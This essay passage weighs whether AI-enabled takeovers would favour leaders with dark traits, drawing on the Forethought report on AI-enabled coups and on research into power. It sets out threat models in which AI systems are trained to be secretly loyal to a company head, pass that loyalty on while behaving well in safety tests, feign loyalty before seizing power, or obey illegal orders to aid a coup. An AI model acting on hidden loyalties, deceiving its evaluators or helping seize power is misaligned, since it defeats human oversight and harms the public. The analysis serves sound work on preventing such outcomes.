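There is better evidence that refusals limit what people can do once they have some power. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, where opponents of the coup had gathered, and the coup collapsed after three days. Earlier filters had not stopped the plotters from rising through the Communist Party and the security services, but their coup failed because they still needed soldiers to carry it out.

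If refusals by human helpers never kept anyone out of power, replacing those helpers with AI would not bring worse people to power. It would still let bad leaders carry out orders that the helpers would have refused.

### AI workforces loyal to one leader

In Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how AI could replace the helpers a leader would otherwise need. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. They estimate that if such a system were as efficient as the human brain, an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of it by 2030.

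A head of state could demand the systems' loyalty openly. In one of the report's scenarios, tensions with a rival country are rising and the army urgently wants robot soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority when they conflict. As a result, the robots will obey illegal orders in some situations, including orders that help a coup.

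A company head would probably need to be more secretive. The report describes roughly this sequence:

1. The company trains AI systems to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want the systems to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers say this would hurt productivity.
2. The head of the company tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him.
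3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next and behaves well in safety tests.
4. The government and the army buy the company's systems, or use them to design weapons.
5. The head orders the systems to seize power.

The second step would once have needed several engineers, any of whom could have refused or told a journalist. If AI does their work, nobody else at the company has to know.

A leader could also keep the strongest AI for himself. The head of a company might demand unrestricted, unmonitored access, arguing that it would make him more productive. He could then use the AI to plan his political strategy or hack into military systems while his opponents relied on weaker models. In 2025, when the report appeared, American companies did not have to disclose how capable their internal models were, so outsiders might not have known about the gap.

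One reply is that AI could be harder to corrupt than people. If developers trained every system to obey the law and not help with coups, a plotter's entire workforce would refuse to take part. The three researchers agree that AI will not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and they expect considerable pressure to make it follow laws and ethical norms. They recommend that the rules for AI behavior explicitly ban helping with coups.

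But it may be hard to specify exactly what the systems should do. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may each claim that the other is breaking the law, and a robot soldier would have to decide which of them is right. Armies have so far built AI systems to follow instructions and left legal judgements to human operators. They may not want weapons that dispute orders on constitutional grounds. A war could also push a government to deploy systems before testing them properly.

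Copies of one AI system also tend to make the same decision, whereas people differ. Suppose that a plot needs 100 human helpers and that each of them independently has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

If 100 copies of the same AI system replace the human helpers, and the only uncertainty is whether the developers trained that system to expose plots, the chance that the plot is exposed may be only 5%. Human helpers are not fully independent, because they may all fear the same police chief, but the calculation shows why the report recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers. Even that may not be enough. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter could succeed with 10% of the military's AI systems if the other 90% did nothing during a crisis.

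A plotter could also be wrong about whether the AI systems are loyal to him. If they were only pretending, the coup might succeed for a while before they took power themselves. That risk could deter a would-be dictator, but only if he suspects it.

### Who is best placed to seize power

According to the report, the people most likely to stage such a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. Heads of state already have legal authority over the army and can argue that military AI should obey them. Davidson thinks programming robot soldiers to obey the head of state might be legal under current American law, although he considers it contrary to the Constitution's intent. A head of state who won that argument would not need a brilliant strategy or any secret loyalties.

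Company leaders have less authority but more control over how AI systems turn out. The report describes them as the people most likely to plant secret loyalties, especially if they have already replaced most of their employees with AI. This is a new kind of danger. Davidson said he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take over a country. He gave two reasons: the weapons needed soldiers, who were loyal to the state, and governments bought from several companies, which would have had to conspire. If one company supplied the AI that controlled an army's robots, neither obstacle would remain.

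The argument about character applies mainly to company leaders. An elected president has already passed a political filter, so AI would remove only the limits on what the president could do afterwards. If heads of state are more likely to plot than company leaders, how founders rise to the top matters less than it first seems.

### The people who can still refuse a founder

Some people could refuse the heads of AI companies, and the staff who helped reverse Sam Altman's dismissal clearly had power. However, few of these people were choosing a leader for his character, and their power may decline. A researcher's threat to quit is effective only while the company needs researchers, and AI companies are trying to automate AI research. Forethought warns that this could leave only a few senior leaders with access to the most capable systems. Founders who faced a weaker filter than politicians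 during their rise could then face an even weaker one.

None of this shows that the current heads of AI companies have bad characters. If one of them never went through the filter, others know less about his character, but he might have passed.

### What a filter is worth among ten leaders

A simple example shows how much difference a filter could make. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 candidates for power (4%) are high in a dark trait. A political filter lets through 10% of the others but only half as large a share, 5%, of those who are high in the trait:

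960 × 0.10 = 96 others

40 × 0.05 = 2 high in the trait

Of the 98 who get through, about 2% are high in the trait. If ten leaders come from this group, the chance that at least one of them is high in the trait is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 19%

using the unrounded share. With no filter, it is

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%

The filter removes almost half of the risk, but nearly one in five groups of ten would still include such a leader. Even without the filter, about two in three groups would include none.

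Nobody has measured how strict the real filter is. The next table keeps the 4% starting figure and changes only how easily people high in the trait get through.

| Chance of getting through, compared with others | Share of leaders high in the trait | Chance of at least one among ten |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as likely | 1.0% | 10% |
| Half as likely | 2.0% | 19% |
| Equally likely | 4.0% | 34% |
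| Twice as likely | 7.7% | 55% |

The bottom row describes a process that rewards dark traits, as some political systems may. In such a system, removing the filter would help.

The calculation treats the ten leaders as independent draws. Leaders of AI companies often share investors and know one another, so the same mistake could let through several who are high in the trait. Groups with none would then be more common, and so would groups with two or three. The number of leaders matters too. If one of ten unfiltered leaders, picked at random, took control of everything, the chance that he was high in the trait would be only 4%, but the other nine could no longer restrain him.

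### Whether AI would favour a different kind of person

In *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, the philosopher William MacAskill treats preventing autocracy as a high priority. He argues that superintelligent AI would concentrate power because human labour would lose its value and one person could in principle control the entire army and economy. He also said in a podcast that global dictators would probably have worse values than is ideal, because the process of becoming one selects for Machiavellianism, sadism and other dark traits.

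Wei Dai, a computer scientist, questioned this in a reply to MacAskill's post. He agreed that the path to dictatorship had selected for dark traits in the past. But he thought that taking over with AI might require less political manoeuvring and less will to dominate other people, and more technical foresight and a better understanding of the stakes for the very long-term future. He found it unclear whether such a dictator would have worse values than the average person, and he had a fairly low opinion of the average person's values.

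Dai's argument is stronger than it may first appear, because helpers can obstruct people with dark traits but also give manipulative leaders someone to exploit. Stalin spent years playing his colleagues against one another, and someone with less talent for intrigue would probably have lost. That talent is worth much less when a leader has no colleagues to manipulate. A reserved engineer who dislikes giving orders to people could never have risen as Stalin did, but might be able to give orders to machines.

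*What is malevolence?* gives several reasons to expect the opposite. In a 2019 study, people who scored higher on any of the four dark tetrad traits wanted power more. Narcissists are more willing to take part in office politics and consider themselves better at it. People with dark traits may consider options that others would rule out as immoral. The essay adds that ruthless and risk-tolerant leaders may do best in unstable times, and the arrival of very powerful AI could be such a time. It cites the political scientist Jeff Colgan, who argues that revolutions select for ambitious, ruthless and risk-tolerant people.

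Some of the essay's evidence points the other way. People high in psychopathy, especially its impulsive traits, more often end up in prison or homeless, and narcissists can lose allies once others see through them. The essay also leaves open whether leaders would have darker traits if AI concentrated power in fewer hands.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Dai is mostly concerned with the skills a takeover requires, which AI could well change. The case for dark traits depends more on who would want to take over. AI changes that less, because someone still has to decide to overthrow a government and rule over people who never agreed to it, however easy the plan becomes.

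That decision could select more strongly than any political filter. Return to the 1,000 unfiltered candidates, and suppose that people high in the trait are ten times as likely as others to seize power when they get the chance. If everyone has the same chance and is equally likely to succeed, the share of successful plotters who are high in the trait is

(40 × 10) ÷ (40 × 10 + 960) ≈ 29%

compared with 4% of the candidates. With the political filter from the earlier example, it would be 17%. The factor of ten is invented, and a smaller one would make the problem less serious. But if it is anywhere near right, most of the danger comes from who chooses to act, and a technical path to power does not remove it.

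Some people might seize power for reasons that have little to do with dark traits. Forethought's report includes a fictional scientist, Nathan Reeves, who runs a government AI project and fears that defence officials will turn his technology into a weapon. He makes the systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president escalates a conflict with another country, Reeves surrounds the White House with robots and promises a more rational government. He fits Dai's description of someone with technical foresight and a strong sense of the stakes.

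Knowing the stakes offers little protection, though, because people with dark traits can have sincere moral beliefs. *What is malevolence?* notes that Stalin repeatedly risked prison and his life for communism, and that Hitler was a vegetarian for moral reasons. A very narcissistic person may honestly believe that only he can save the world and that anyone in his way deserves to lose, so he could easily believe that the future depends on his taking control.

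An AI-enabled dictator with average values would be much better than Stalin, but probably worse than a leader who had passed a strict filter. The average person would be a poor choice for unlimited power, even though Dai may be right that an AI-enabled dictator would be no worse than the average person.

### Whether power changes people more than selection does

Selection would matter less if power made almost anyone callous. Suppose 4% of leaders start out high in a dark trait and power makes 10% of the others just as callous. About 14% of leaders would end up that way. A filter that reduced the starting share to 2% would lower the final share only to about 12%, so limiting leaders' power would be more useful than choosing them carefully.

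The most famous evidence that power corrupts is the Stanford prison experiment of 1971. Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to act as guards or prisoners in a mock prison, and ended the experiment after six days because some guards had become abusive. Records published decades later showed that the organisers had encouraged the guards to be tough. In a similar British study, which the BBC broadcast in 2002, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that power corrupts by itself.

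Later researchers mostly studied the feeling of power. In a method that Adam Galinsky and his colleagues introduced in 2003, some participants write about a time when they had power over someone. Others write about a time when someone had power over them, or about what they did the day before. The memory of having power is meant to make people feel powerful, and researchers then compare how the groups behave. Many studies reported that feeling powerful made people act more boldly or selfishly.

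These results have not held up well. Participants may guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly, a concern that *Power Manipulation Methods and Demand Effects* found "cannot be dismissed". In that research, power made people slightly more willing to take risks when nothing was at stake, but had no significant effect on either of two measures with real consequences. In another study, participants who felt powerful played golf and darts much better. *Direct and conceptual replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* repeated that study and concluded that power may have little or no effect on such skills.

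In a similar case, researchers reported that "power posing", or standing in an expansive posture, raised people's testosterone and made them take more risks. According to the research blog Data Colada, a replication found that the posture made people say they felt more powerful but did not change their behaviour or hormones.

Lammers, Galinsky and two co-authors have defended the recall method. *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* reports four experiments in which the effects shrank or reversed when participants found it hard to remember a time when they had power. If this is right, some replications may have failed because participants struggled to think of an example.

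That could be true, but psychologists have explained away failures like this before. Recalling power is a form of priming, in which a small cue is supposed to change later behaviour without the person noticing. In the best-known priming experiment, people walked more slowly after seeing words connected with old age. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) describes how researchers who failed to get the same result published their studies as discoveries about when the effect occurs. Large independent studies later failed to find it, and most of the theory's supporters stopped researching it. Across social priming, 12 of 18 replications that involved an original author found a significant effect in the expected direction, compared with none of the 52 by independent teams.

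None of these studies of golf, posture or walking speed measured whether people became crueller. They mainly show that making people feel powerful for a few minutes is a poor way to study the effects of having power.

Experiments that give people real power over others provide better evidence that power corrupts. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) had participants lead small groups and decide how to divide real money. Leaders could take more for themselves by making the group as a whole worse off, and those with more followers and more freedom to decide did this more often. Honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. However, taking extra money in a laboratory game is very different from ruling a country.

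Power may also bring out differences that were already there. In a survey of working adults and an experiment, Katherine DeCelles and her colleagues (2012) found that feeling powerful was associated with more selfish behaviour in people who cared little about being moral, but less in people who cared a lot. The experiment relied on feelings of power, so it needs the same caution as the others. If the result is right, choosing leaders well becomes more important as their power grows.

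Anderson and colleagues found no sign that gaining power at work made people more disagreeable, but no experiment can safely reproduce the effects of ruling without opposition for 20 years. AI could make such rule more common. Forethought points out that a coup leader could replace even his closest allies with AI once he was in power. Some of those allies might have told him when he was going too far. In his post on improving the future, MacAskill calls for AI advisers that don't flatter their users and that encourage them to act on their better motives, at least when the stakes are highest. However, a leader who wanted only agreement could ask for an AI adviser that always agreed with him.
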